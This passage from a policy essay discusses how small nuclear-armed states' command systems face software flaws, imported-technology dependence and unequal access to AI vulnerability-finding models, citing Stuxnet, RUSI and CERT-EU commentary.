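North Korea also offers the best evidence that a small, closed system can keep out even a very capable attacker. In May 2015, Reuters reported that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear weapons program around the time of the Stuxnet attack on Iran. Its sources said the attempt failed because the country's secrecy and isolated communications prevented American agents from getting the malware onto the right machines. The report relies on unnamed officials and concerns weapons production,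 not launch orders.

A small state may still lack the people to find the flaws in its systems. In a hypothetical example, a large state has 200 flaws within an attacker's reach and a small one has 20. If the large state finds and fixes 95 percent of its flaws and the small state only half, each has ten left. If better AI then raises the large state's rate to 99 percent but the small state can't use it, the large state has two flaws left and the small one still has ten. The small state would also get down to two if it could fix 90 percent.

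A country that imports a radio or an aircraft may not get the source code, and would then have to wait for the supplier to fix a flaw. The supplier's government may know about the flaw first. Imported technology also adds code that a small force may not need, as the Windows system on British submarines probably does. Counting weapons is therefore a poor way to estimate how much software a country depends on.

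A single fault can also disable a larger share of a small force. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so a hidden fault on that boat could disable every weapon Britain has ready to launch. A fault in one American Minuteman squadron would affect 50 of the 400 deployed missiles and none of the US submarines.

Hayes (2022), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific*, notes that the older nuclear-armed states still have much analog technology. States that built their systems later avoid the difficulty of connecting old machines to new ones, but they may also lack an analog link to fall back on. China has made up for this by using couriers and storing warheads apart from missiles, neither of which requires old electronics. A late-built system is probably safer only if it stays small and keeps physical barriers of this kind, but China and North Korea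 both seem to be moving toward faster and more integrated systems.

### Who has the best flaw-finding models?

AI could make up for some of a small state's shortage of specialists, but American companies control the strongest public models. Britain is better placed than most because its AI Security Institute has tested Claude Mythos Preview. The institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Those were practice networks, though, and giving a model the code of a launch system would be very different.

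In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Tuncdogan (2026) warns that an AI supplier's policies or prices, or American export controls, could cut off British access to its models at any time. The supplier might also see secret source code and system diagrams, so its staff, owners and data handling would become matters of British national security. Tuncdogan proposes a British-controlled platform that would send ordinary code to the best commercial model and secret code to a model on the government's own computers. This is sensible, but the weaker model could then be the one searching the most important code. The British government has invited technology companies to help develop AI for national cyber defense, though PoliticsHome reports that the details remain unclear.

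Other governments are trying to build their own tools. France has a domestic AI company, Mistral, that works with its armed forces. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes an AI penetration-testing system that CERT-EU built to protect European Union institutions, which do not run nuclear forces. China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system for finding flaws, according to Tuncdogan. Little is public about what Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea use on their command systems.

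Any of these states can download an open-weight model and run it on an isolated network, so that it can examine secret code without exposing it to a foreign company. The model may be some months behind the best ones, but that matters less for a launch program short enough to search repeatedly. The larger obstacle for a small state may be finding enough engineers to check the model's results and test the patches.

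Attackers can use foreign AI models more easily than defenders can. Someone looking for flaws in a commercial radio can use a foreign company's model under a false name without revealing any secrets of their own. The owner of a launch network can't safely do the same with its own programs. A government that knows its rivals have better models, and can't be sure its communication links would survive an attack, may let commanders launch earlier in a crisis. That would make a sudden attack on its leaders less likely to succeed, but people who know less about what is happening would make more of the launch decisions.
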